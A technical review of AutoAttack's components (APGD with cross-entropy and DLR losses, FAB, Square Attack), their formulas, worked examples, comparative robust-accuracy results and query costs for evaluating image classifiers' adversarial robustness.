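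DLR had no advantage on ordinary robust networks. Among the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, APGD found more adversarial examples with the margin loss than with DLR on all ten, by 0.16 to 0.90 points. Cross-entropy beat DLR on seven of them, once by only 0.01. DLR had the best average over the 43 models because it did much better on a few unusual defenses. Croce and Hein claim only that DLR is comparable to the margin loss and has less severe failures, which is a sensible reason to prefer it for an attack that nobody will tune. The choice of loss made little difference under the l2 norm.

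### Targeted DLR

An untargeted attack chases whichever wrong class is currently the runner-up, though another class may be easier to reach. A targeted attack picks one wrong class t and pushes towards it. AutoAttack repeats this for the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. The loss is

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

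The denominator includes the fourth logit to handle cases where the target class ranks third. If the denominator were z_π1 − z_π3, it would equal the numerator in those cases, so the loss would be stuck at −1 and have no gradient. With logits 5, 3, 1 and −1 and the third class as the target, the actual formula gives −4/5. Because it uses a fourth logit, targeted DLR needs at least four classes, so standard AutoAttack can't run unchanged on a two- or three-class problem.

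Croce and Hein ran both forms through APGD, using five restarts for the untargeted form and nine target classes for the targeted form. The targeted form gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models; the exception was a defense with a discontinuous activation function. The difference was 1.1 to 5.8 points on the ten CIFAR-10 models just mentioned. On a defense by Kim and Wang, robust accuracy was 48.41% with the untargeted form and 35.93% with the targeted form. Part of the gain may come from the targeted form's extra iterations, since it used 900 per image and the untargeted form used 500. On MNIST, the untargeted form was stronger on six of nine models, but Square Attack beat both.

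### Why cross-entropy stays

AutoAttack keeps cross-entropy even though its single untargeted run with this loss never beat the targeted DLR attack on deterministic CIFAR and ImageNet models. Raising the cross-entropy loss always lowers the network's confidence in the correct class. This matters for randomized models, where an image that barely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run. Cross-entropy did better than untargeted DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such models. It also takes only 100 iterations per image, against 900 for the targeted DLR attack's nine targets.

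### Do the 2020 results hold on newer models?

Xie and colleagues tested the losses on 29 leading models from RobustBench, using 100 steps and the same attack strategy for each loss. On all 18 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, PGD with untargeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD with cross-entropy, by 0.14 to 5.41 points. On ImageNet, cross-entropy was stronger on eight of 11 models with PGD, by at most 0.75 points, and on seven with APGD, with one tie. DLR led by much more on one ImageNet model that mixes two classifiers, where robust accuracy was 61.05% with DLR and 67.55% with cross-entropy.

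The ImageNet result shouldn't have been a surprise, because the only l∞ ImageNet model Croce and Hein tested already had a robust accuracy of 30.9% under APGD with cross-entropy and 32.0% with untargeted DLR.

One possible explanation is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, several wrong ones often have similar logits, and DLR then puts most of its weight on separating the runner-up from the third class. This can't be the full explanation, because DLR beat cross-entropy by almost five points on a network for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The training method may matter more. In Croce and Hein's data, cross-entropy was stronger on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (44.56% against 46.03%), and DLR was stronger on the TRADES network (54.04% against 55.08%).

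The margin loss has usually done better than untargeted DLR in later tests. It gave the lower robust accuracy on 28 of Xie and colleagues' 29 models under PGD, and on 39 of the 40 models that Yu and Xu tested. Xie and colleagues' own probability margin loss beat all three losses. For a single untargeted run on an ordinary robust network, the margin loss is probably a better choice than DLR. These results don't directly weaken AutoAttack, because the standard version uses DLR only in its targeted form. On the 2020 ImageNet model, targeted DLR gave 27.7%, well below either untargeted attack.

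### Floating-point error and rescaled cross-entropy

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and repaired its scale. Before each step, their loss divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, so that the gap always becomes 1. The attack treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. They compared the losses using PGD with momentum, 100 iterations and a step size that shrinks steadily from 2ε. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, in robust accuracy:

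| Network | CE | Margin | DLR | Rescaled CE | Lowest figure on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

Rescaled cross-entropy gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four losses on all 40 models. In these four rows, it came within half a point of the RobustBench figures, although those come from attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

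The explanation is less convincing than the numbers. Only the network of Atzmon and colleagues has logits large enough to make the gradient vanish. The logit gap never exceeds 10 on the TRADES network and is below 1 on the hypersphere network. Yu and Xu attribute the remaining gains to smaller rounding errors, which they find are lowest when the gap is about 1. But they also ran PGD on the TRADES network in half, single and double precision, and the measured robustness hardly changed. If rounding were the main problem, double precision should have solved most of it.

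Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient, even in exact arithmetic, and this seems a likelier cause. With logits 5, 3 and 1, cross-entropy gives the runner-up 7.4 times as much weight in the gradient as the third class. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the ratio to 1.2, so the wrong classes get almost equal weight. On a network with very small logits, such as the hypersphere network, rescaling shifts the weight back toward the runner-up. Yu and Xu themselves argue that the margin and DLR losses suffer from ignoring most of the logits, which also affects the gradient's direction.

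Instead of fixing the gap at 1, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derived a formula for the scale that makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. They recompute this scale at every step. For an image that a two-class network still labels correctly, the formula gives a best gap of about 1.28, so the earlier choice was already close. The gains were correspondingly small, at most 0.19 points on 15 CIFAR-10 models under the l∞ norm, and results were slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

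### Starting with cross-entropy and switching to DLR

Each loss works better than the other on some networks, so an attack could use both in one run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity presented a very simple version of this in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* at the ESANN conference in April 2026. They use cross-entropy in APGD's initialization and untargeted DLR afterwards. The initialization only computes the gradient for the first step, so cross-entropy affects the direction of just one step out of 100, though that step is one of the longest.

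A refined version, A+, adds a few early steps that push away from the class ranked tenth. Because of the denominator in targeted DLR, these steps also lower the correct logit and raise the third and fourth. The results below are for two l∞ networks at ε = 8/255, with one run of 100 steps for each untargeted attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 70.28% | 272 s | 37.43% | 648 s |
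| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 32.52% | 647 s |
| DLR first, then CE | 69.55% | 274 s | 36.45% | 648 s |
| CE first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s | 31.44% | 648 s |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 31.40% | 648 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 31.28% | 3,294 s |

On CIFAR-10, A+ came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Even the reversed order beat pure cross-entropy, so using a different loss for the first step helped whichever loss came first. Al-Najjar and Jelasity didn't test full ImageNet, where DLR is least reliable as the main loss.

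They suggest putting the hybrid into AutoAttack, but judging by their own figures, this would hardly change the ensemble's results. On the eight networks where they tried both, combining targeted DLR with A+ rather than cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points. The hybrid is more useful to someone who doesn't have enough compute to run the targeted attack at all.

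## FAB and Square Attack: the two components that work differently

APGD looks for a higher loss within a fixed set of allowed changes to the input. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, with no preset limit on its size. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without computing a gradient. Croce and Hein included both FAB and Square Attack because some models resist one kind of search almost completely but are easily fooled by another.

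### How FAB finds small changes

FAB tries to solve this problem for each image x of class c:

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ such that fₗ(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for some wrong class l,

with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. Here f gives the logits. One run therefore produces a distance for each image, and the distances give an estimate of robust accuracy at every radius. If the smallest changes found for four images are 3, 6, 9 and 12 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, robust accuracy is at most 50% at ε = 8/255 and 25% at ε = 10/255. PGD needs a new run for each radius.

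With a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes is flat and simple geometry gives the nearest point on it. A neural network's boundary is curved, so FAB replaces it with a flat approximation and updates the approximation at every step. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* defines the approximate boundary for wrong class l, at the current image xᵢ, as the set of points z where

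fₗ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) + ⟨∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ), z − xᵢ⟩ = 0.

The distance from xᵢ to this hyperplane is |fₗ − f_c| / ‖∇fₗ − ∇f_c‖_q, where q is 2 for the l2 norm and 1 for the l∞ norm. FAB picks the class with the nearest hyperplane. It then computes two shortest moves onto that hyperplane, δᵢ from the current image and δ_orig from the original image, and combines them:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip( (1 − α)(xᵢ + η·δᵢ) + α(x_orig + η·δ_orig) )

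α = min( ‖δᵢ‖ / (‖δᵢ‖ + ‖δ_orig‖), α_max ).

The weight α pulls the search towards the original image. The factor η is slightly above 1, so the step overshoots the approximate boundary and is more likely to cross the real one. If the new image fools the classifier, FAB saves it when it is the closest so far, then moves back towards the original:

x ← (1 − β)·x_orig + β·x, with β = 0.9.

The next iteration starts from that point. FAB repeatedly crosses the boundary and steps back, following the boundary to points closer and closer to the original image.

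On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB uses α_max = 0.1 and η = 1.05 for every norm. The original experiments on Restricted ImageNet, an easier version of ImageNet with fewer classes, used 0.05 and 1.3. AutoAttack uses a single set of values for all datasets.

### One step on a linear classifier

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and a linear classifier scores the wrong class higher than the correct one by 3a + 4b − 4. At the original image, (0.2, 0.1), this difference is −3, so the classifier is right. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so the l2 distance to the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6, and the nearest boundary point is (0.56, 0.58).

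FAB starts at the original image, so its two moves are identical. It goes 5% past the boundary to (0.578, 0.604), which is 0.63 from the original, and the wrong class leads there by 0.15. FAB saves this image, then moves a tenth of the way back toward the original, to about (0.540, 0.554), where the classification is correct again.

The pull towards the original matters once the search has left the direct line. Suppose FAB restarts from (0.5, 0.1). The nearest boundary point from there is (0.752, 0.436), which is farther from the original than necessary. Moving straight there, with the 5% overshoot, would give an adversarial example at a distance of 0.666. Blending in a tenth of the original's own move gives (0.746, 0.468), at a distance of 0.658. After the move back, the next iteration finds an adversarial example at 0.631, and later iterations find examples at distances approaching 0.6.

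At the end, FAB uses three forward passes to search along the line between its best result and the original image. It assumes the wrong class's lead changes evenly along this line and moves to the point where the lead should be zero. In the example, this takes the first adversarial image from 0.63 to exactly 0.6. On a real network the estimate is approximate, so FAB repeats it.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so when one pixel reaches a limit, the others must change more to compensate. FAB solves this constrained projection exactly, in about the time it takes to sort the pixel values. DeepFool, an older attack that uses the same flat approximation, ignores the limits and clips the image afterwards, which can leave it short of the boundary. DeepFool also stops at its first success and does not bias its steps towards the original image. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for l∞ robustness,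 the average size of a successful change was 0.032 with DeepFool and 0.024 with FAB, or about 8 and 6 pixel levels. At ε = 8/255, a gap of that size often determines whether an attack succeeds.

### What FAB gains from having no step size

FAB has no step size to tune, because the distance to the approximate boundary sets the length of each step. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect FAB. Multiplying them all by 1,000 multiplies both the difference between the wrong and correct classes' logits and the gradient of that difference by 1,000, so the hyperplane that approximates the boundary doesn't move.

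The FAB experiments show how much the scale of a network's logits can affect PGD. They included a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss and without adversarial training, reporting a robust accuracy of 31.4% at ε = 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy gave 90.2% with either of two step sizes. After the testers divided the logits by a million, the same attack gave 12.9% with a step of ε/10 and 2.5% with a step of ε/2. FAB gave 0.3% on the original network without rescaling or tuning.

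FAB's lead over PGD was much smaller on average. The comparison covered six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five radii each. Both attacks used 100 restarts, and PGD's step size was chosen by a search over six values. Under the l∞ norm, average robust accuracy was 45.47% with FAB and 46.07% with PGD. Under l2, the averages were 35.57% and 44.94%, or 39.57% and 42.95% without one network that accounted for much of the gap. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was stronger by 0.9 points under l∞ and 1.5 under l2.

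The large l2 gap came from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which they had trained for l∞ robustness. At an l2 radius of 2, its robust accuracy was 57.8% under PGD and 0.2% under FAB. But FAB also had its worst l∞ result on this network. At an l∞ radius of 0.325, slightly beyond the training radius, robust accuracy was 81.3% under FAB and 64.7% under PGD. FAB's resistance to gradient masking therefore depends on the norm as well as the network, so FAB isn't safe to use alone.

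FAB's original selling point was its speed in measuring robustness at several radii. Measuring CIFAR-10 robustness at five radii with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds with PGD and 12,093 with FAB. AutoAttack doesn't benefit from this advantage because it tests only one radius at a time.

### Targeted FAB

The untargeted form of FAB must estimate the boundary with every wrong class to find the nearest one. This requires the gradient of every logit with respect to every input value, a table with one row per class. For a CIFAR-10 image, the table has 10 × 3,072 entries, which easily fits in memory. For an ImageNet image at the common 224 × 224 size, it has 1,000 × 150,528 entries, or about 600 megabytes in single precision, for each image at each iteration.

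Targeted FAB fixes one wrong class t and uses only the boundary between t and the correct class c. It needs just the gradient of fₜ − f_c, so the amount of computation per run no longer grows with the number of classes. AutoAttack runs it for 100 iterations on each of the nine classes that targeted DLR also uses. An image that ends up in some other wrong class still counts as an adversarial example.

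The targeted form can't switch to a nearer boundary partway through. On ImageNet, it also targets only nine of the 999 wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found that the targeted form gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted form on 29 of 32 models, tied on two and lost on one. Most reductions were under one percentage point, but the largest was 4.71 points. As with DLR, the targeted form's extra iterations may explain some of the improvement. Croce and Hein couldn't make the same comparison on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet because the untargeted form required too much computation.

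On MNIST, untargeted FAB did better than targeted FAB on eight of nine models, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. AutoAttack uses the targeted form there too, but this barely weakens it because Square Attack does better than either form.

AutoAttack switched to the targeted forms in August 2020, according to its code documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020). AutoAttack+, a version that needs more computation, still runs untargeted FAB with five restarts alongside targeted FAB.

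### How Square Attack works

Square Attack needs only the classifier's output scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it for attackers who can send images to a model but can't look inside it. AutoAttack's testers have full access to the model, but they use Square Attack to check models whose gradients may be useless.

For the l∞ norm, Square Attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it raises or lowers each of the three color channels by the full ε, choosing the direction at random. At ε = 8/255, a color value of 120 starts at 112 or 128.

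The attack then repeats a simple procedure:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each color channel, choose a sign at random and add +2ε or −2ε to every value in the square. Then clip the result to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range.
3. Run the classifier on the new image. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, and otherwise discard it.

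The attack stops when the classifier makes an error or the queries run out. Adding 2ε and clipping sets every value in the square to its upper or lower limit, whatever it was before. A red value at 112 either rises to 128 or stays at 112. The attack therefore searches only the corners of the allowed set, where PGD with a very large step also ends up on some obstructed models.

The squares start large to make rough progress and shrink over time to make finer corrections. AutoAttack's first squares cover about 80% of the image. On a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image, their sides are 29 pixels long, which leaves only 16 possible positions and, with eight combinations of signs, 128 possible changes. The attack halves the area at set points, so the side falls to 20 pixels after 10 queries, 14 after 50 and 10 after 200.

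Croce and Hein run Square Attack for 5,000 queries, but they use a schedule for shrinking the squares that was designed for 10,000. The squares are therefore still three or four pixels wide when the attack stops, and it never reaches the finest stage of its search. An attacker who used more queries could expect to break some more images.

Square Attack doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, because it only checks whether the correct class's lead shrank. Under the l2 norm, changing one part of the image more means changing another part less, so the l2 version of the attack moves some of the allowed change from one window to another.

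### Query efficiency in 2020

Queries are the main cost for an attacker without access to the model's internals, and Square Attack needed far fewer than its rivals. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on three normally trained ImageNet networks at an l∞ radius of 0.05, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. They compared it with SignHunter, a recent attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly that estimates the signs of the gradient from the scores:

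| Network | Average queries, Square Attack | Average queries, SignHunter |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 471 |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 129 |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 95 |

Square Attack also failed on fewer images. These networks were easy targets because they had no defense and the radius was about three times the one normally used for robust ImageNet models. The results were state of the art in 2020, but they are weak evidence of how the attack ranks among today's black-box methods.

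Square Attack is efficient mostly because of the shape of its changes. On ResNet-50, replacing the squares with the same number of randomly scattered pixels raised the average number of queries from 73 to more than 300. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised it only to 91. Convolutional networks process an image in small neighboring patches, so a compact block of one color probably has a stronger effect than scattered pixels, whose effects partly cancel out.

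### Where each attack was strongest

On MNIST, Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four components on eight of Croce and Hein's nine models and tied on the ninth, where accuracy was zero. On those eight, it beat the better of the two APGD attacks by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. The full ensemble was never more than 0.16 points lower than Square Attack alone, so the other three attacks added almost nothing. Gradient masking is a plausible reason, given how badly PGD did on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under the l2 norm.

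Square Attack was much weaker than targeted APGD with the DLR loss on ordinary robust CIFAR-10 models, leaving robust accuracy 7 to 10 points higher on the ten most robust at ε = 8/255. It is still useful on such models because beating a gradient-based attack is a sign of gradient masking. Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy on seven CIFAR-10 models, including the network of Atzmon and colleagues, which has very large logits. There it reduced robust accuracy to 47.99%, compared with 79.67% for APGD. It was the best single attack on only one CIFAR-10 model, a defense with a discontinuous activation function.

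FAB was the best single attack on five CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, first network | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% |
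| Mustafa and colleagues | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% |

Cross-entropy estimated robustness poorly on all five, and on the first four it was off by more than 20 points. FAB beat targeted DLR by at most 2.42 points.

### The worst failure of each component

Each component also failed badly on at least one model. The gaps below compare its robust accuracy with that of the best single attack on the same model:

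| Component | Its worst result | Best single attack on that model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 |
| Square Attack | 88.55% | 0.01% | 88.5 |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 |

Croce and Hein give a largest gap of 70 points for Square Attack, but that figure excludes the models they tested at less common radii. For one of those, a model by Pang and colleagues tested at ε = 0.02, the gap was 88.5 points. Targeted DLR and FAB broke nearly every image, while Square Attack broke only about one in twenty of the images the network had classified correctly.

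FAB broke no images on the model with the discontinuous activation function, probably because a linear approximation is little help in finding a boundary full of jumps. It did almost as badly on a defense by Chan and colleagues. Robust accuracy on that model was 58.13% under FAB and 71.43% under Square Attack, but 2.06% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.53% with targeted DLR. A tester who distrusted gradients and ran only Square Attack would have concluded that this defense was one of the best available.

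Randomized models are difficult for both attacks. FAB returns images on or very near the decision boundary, so a slight change in the model's behavior can undo the misclassification. Croce and Hein therefore left FAB out of three of their nine tests on such models. In the other six, robust accuracy was about 30 to 59 points higher under FAB than under APGD with cross-entropy. They adapted Square Attack to average the score over 20 passes before accepting a change, and cut it to 1,000 iterations to save time. Even so, robust accuracy on a randomized ensemble by Wang, Shi and Osher was 78.61% under Square Attack, compared with 48.81% under APGD with cross-entropy. The version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses now runs neither FAB nor Square Attack.

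A designer could also aim a defense at Square Attack directly. The attack relies on small improvements in the score, so if the model rounds its scores before returning them, most helpful changes leave the score the same and the attack discards them. A model could also adjust its scores so that the correct class's lead seems to grow when it is shrinking, without changing any decision. Either defense could work against an outside attacker who sees only the scores. A white-box tester can remove the rounding or adjustment and attack the original logits, but AutoAttack doesn't do this automatically.

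### Whether FAB is still worth running

In the 2020 data, FAB looks much more valuable compared with untargeted DLR than with targeted DLR. Targeted FAB gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD with DLR on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, but targeted APGD with DLR gave lower robust accuracy than targeted FAB on 30 of the 36. Once AutoAttack included targeted DLR, FAB had far fewer images left to break.

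On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, targeted FAB left robust accuracy 0.33 to 0.58 points higher than targeted DLR did. The full ensemble, which adds cross-entropy, FAB and Square Attack to targeted DLR, lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.24 points. On the six models trained for l2 robustness, the three additional attacks made no difference at the precision Croce and Hein report.

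Researchers now sometimes leave FAB out because they consider it weak. In the June 2026 preprint *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang calls it "significantly less effective" than the other attacks and no threat to the models tested. Wang follows an earlier robustness study by Bartoldson and colleagues in omitting FAB, but gives no FAB results. Even an attack that breaks few images can be worth including if no other attack breaks them.

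Wang's results give some indirect support for omitting FAB. Robust accuracies for existing models, including the leading ones on RobustBench, were about 0.5 points higher than on the leaderboard. Wang attributes this difference to running 40 steps per attack instead of 100, so omitting FAB probably had very little effect. The estimate is rough because the CIFAR tests used only a quarter of the test images.

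Leaving FAB out is harder to justify when testing Wang's own defense. This defense replaces a network's last layer with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class, and calculates some of those examples from the network's own predictions, so a tiny change to an image can flip a prediction and make the outputs jump. Wang keeps Square Attack for this reason and also generates adversarial examples on smoother copies of the model. FAB might well fail here, as it did on the discontinuous model in 2020, but Croce and Hein wanted several different attacks for cases like this, where a defense has unreliable gradients.

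The 2020 figures also put an upper bound on FAB's contribution on unusual defenses. Across all 49 deterministic models, the ensemble's robust accuracy was never more than 4.26 points below that of the best of the other three attacks, so leaving out FAB could not have raised any result by more than that. The largest gap was on Wang and Zhang's first network. FAB's actual contribution may be smaller, since the other three attacks combined may have broken more images than the best of them did alone.

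Removing FAB would probably not noticeably change the ranking of ordinary adversarially trained networks. It is worth keeping for new kinds of defense, because a few points can matter and nobody knows beforehand which attack will fail. The case for keeping Square Attack is stronger, since it is the only component that still works when gradients carry no information.

FAB also has newer competition at its original task, finding the smallest successful change. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) presents an attack that takes ordinary projected-gradient steps but adjusts the radius as it goes, to bring the radius as close as possible to the decision boundary. In almost all the settings tested, the changes it found were on average as small as or smaller than those of competing attacks. A tester who wants to measure robustness at many radii therefore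 has alternatives to FAB, though AutoAttack's standard version still includes it.

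## How the four attacks are combined and what they cost

AutoAttack combines its four attacks by taking the worst case for each image. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly and none of the four attacks changes that label.

A run begins by classifying the unaltered test images and setting aside the ones the model gets wrong. The others go through the attacks in this order:

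1. APGD with cross-entropy runs once, for 100 iterations.
2. Targeted APGD with DLR runs for 100 iterations on each of nine wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB also runs for 100 iterations on each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries.

After each attack, AutoAttack removes the images on which the attack succeeded and runs the next attack only on the rest. The result is the share of all test images left at the end.

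Apart from random variation, the order of the attacks doesn't affect the result, because an image that any of them can break will eventually be broken. The order does affect the amount of computation. Square Attack is much weaker than targeted DLR on ordinary robust models. If it ran first, it would use all 5,000 queries on many images that a gradient-based attack would then break, often within 200.

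A sequential run doesn't measure each attack's strength. FAB, for example, may break no images because earlier attacks have already broken every one it could. Croce and Hein's code has a separate, slower option that runs each attack on all the images. The 2020 figures for single attacks also cover the whole test set.

### What combining the attacks adds

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 44.28% under the best single attack and 44.04% under the ensemble of all four, a difference of 24 of the 10,000 test images. The difference was larger on some unusual defenses. Robust accuracy fell from 29.10% to 26.93% on Wang and Zhang's second network, or by 217 images, and from 35.41% to 34.22% on Kim and Wang's defense.

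Croce and Hein point out that attacks of similar strength can break different images, because what stops one attack may not stop another. An untargeted attack may never reach a class that a targeted attack tries, and FAB may find the decision boundary where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has vanished. A different random start can also lead the same attack to a different local maximum of the loss.

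On Wang and Zhang's second network, two of the attacks were nearly equal in strength. Targeted FAB left 29.10% of the images correctly classified, targeted DLR left 29.73%, and the full ensemble left 26.93%. If these two attacks account for the ensemble's whole result, FAB broke 280 images that DLR missed, and DLR broke 217 that FAB missed. Most of the images that withstood one attack also withstood the other. If the attacks had failed independently, only about 9% of the images would have withstood both.

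### Counting the queries

The compute needed for a run depends on the attacks' budgets. A query here is either a forward pass through the network, which gives the logits, or a backward pass, which gives a gradient. Each APGD iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, while Square Attack needs only forward passes. FAB needs about three queries per iteration, probably a forward and a backward pass to approximate the decision boundary and another forward pass to check whether the new image fools the classifier.

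Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?*, recorded the queries and running time after each stage. The measurements below are for a CIFAR-10 network attacked at ε = 8/255, averaged over 1,000 images:

| Stage | Queries for an image that survives | Average queries measured | Time for 1,000 images | Images still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 × 2 = 200 | 196 | 74 s | 71.4% |
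| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 × 2 = 1,800 | 1,244 | 482 s | 67.8% |
| Targeted FAB | 900 × 3 = 2,700 | 1,850 | 702 s | 67.8% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 3,393 | 1,191 s | 67.8% |
| Total | 9,700 | 6,683 | 2,449 s | 67.8% |

The measured average query counts are lower than the full budgets because each stage attacks only the images that the previous stages failed to break. FAB, for example, averaged 1,850 queries per image over the whole set but ran on only 67.8% of the images, so it used about 2,730 queries for each image it attacked.

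An image that falls to the first attack costs about 200 queries, even if it falls in the first few iterations, because APGD finishes its run anyway. An image that survives everything costs about 9,500 more. Few images fall in between on most models, so a good estimate is

average queries per image ≈ 200 + 9,500 × robust accuracy.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, published AutoAttack's average query count for 30 models, using 1,000 images for each. The estimate matches their counts closely:

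| Dataset and norm | Robust accuracy | Estimated queries | Measured queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 77.1% | 7,525 | 7,566 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 67.8% | 6,641 | 6,691 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 51.0% | 5,045 | 5,074 |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 27.7% | 2,832 | 2,794 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 0.0% | 200 | 192 |

The estimate is slightly low for the three most robust models because it counts only 200 queries for images on which a later attack succeeds. It is slightly high for the ImageNet model, probably because that model misclassifies many images without any attack, and those images need almost no queries.

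More robust models therefore take more compute to test. Raising robust accuracy from 50% to 70% increases the number of queries by nearly 40%, even if the network stays the same size. Scionis and colleagues object that testers can't control how much compute AutoAttack uses. Testers can't save compute by accepting a rougher estimate, or use extra compute to get a better one, without changing the standard settings.

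Most of the queries also go to attacks that usually add little. In the runs by Melis and colleagues, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the queries on the network above and broke no further images. On two other ordinary robust networks, they raised the share of broken images by at most 0.1 percentage points. But on a network with a discontinuous activation function, Square Attack raised the share from 75.6% to 86.5%. A tester who already knew that a model had usable gradients could skip FAB and Square Attack, but testers run them partly to find that out.

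### The two versions of the paper

AutoAttack's design changed between the first and second versions of the 2020 paper. In the first version, APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR and FAB were all untargeted, and each had five random restarts of 100 iterations. The second version made FAB and APGD with DLR targeted, with nine target classes each, and cut APGD with cross-entropy to a single run. Square Attack had 5,000 queries in both versions.

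Croce and Hein made the change so that AutoAttack could handle datasets with many classes and would be faster and more accurate. Most of the saving comes from FAB, whose untargeted form needs a backward pass for every class, or about 12 queries per iteration on CIFAR-10. Counted as above, an image that survived the first version needed about 13,000 queries, compared with 9,700 now. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, untargeted FAB alone would have needed about 500,000 queries per image.

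The new version was also stronger on most CIFAR-10 models. It lowered the robust accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' network only from 59.65% to 59.53%, but that of Wang and Zhang's second network from 29.07% to 26.93%. On a network by Alayrac and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 56.92% to 56.03%. The network's designers had reported 56.30% using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 72,000 queries for a surviving image. The new version found a lower robust accuracy with less than a seventh of the computation. It was slightly weaker on a few models. Robust accuracy rose from 17.99% to 18.50% on the network with the discontinuous activation function, and from 88.43% to 88.50% on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network.

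The revised paper's introduction still says that each gradient-based attack uses five restarts, which was true only of the old design. It also still mentions two models for which AutoAttack didn't lower the reported robust accuracy, while the abstract mentions one. The code documentation gives the current settings. Papers from 2020 may also quote AutoAttack figures from the first version, so small differences from later figures for the same model aren't necessarily errors.

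### AutoAttack+ and the version for randomized models

AutoAttack+ runs the attacks of both versions: the three untargeted attacks with five restarts each, the two targeted attacks, and Square Attack. A CIFAR-10 image that withstands every attack requires about 17,500 queries, 1.8 times as many as the standard version. Since March 2021 the code has also included adapted forms of APGD and Square Attack for the l1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes to an image.

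Randomized models need a different procedure because their gradient changes each time it is computed. Such a model might, for example, add random noise to each image before classifying it. AutoAttack's version for these models uses Expectation over Transformation (EoT). At every iteration, it computes the gradient 20 times at the same image and takes one step based on the average.

Averaging gradients helps because APGD under the l∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose an entry is 1 on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 3. The entry has the wrong sign 37% of the time in a single gradient, but only 7% of the time in the average of 20.

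This version runs untargeted APGD once with cross-entropy and once with DLR. Every iteration takes 40 queries, so an image needs 4,000 queries if the first run breaks it and 8,000 if it survives both. Testing a very weak randomized model therefore takes about 20 times as many queries as testing a very weak deterministic one.

The combination rule also has to change, because a model that misclassifies an example once may not do so again. In their 2020 tests, Croce and Hein ran the model five times on the adversarial examples from each attack. For each test image, they kept the example that fooled the model most often, then measured the model's accuracy on those examples.

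Melis and colleagues report that EoT made almost no difference to AutoAttack's results on ordinary robust networks. Their experiment can't show much about EoT's value, because a deterministic network returns the same gradient each of the 20 times EoT computes it. Their query counts also rose by only about one per image in the first attack, so they can't have averaged 20 gradients per step.

### Variation between runs

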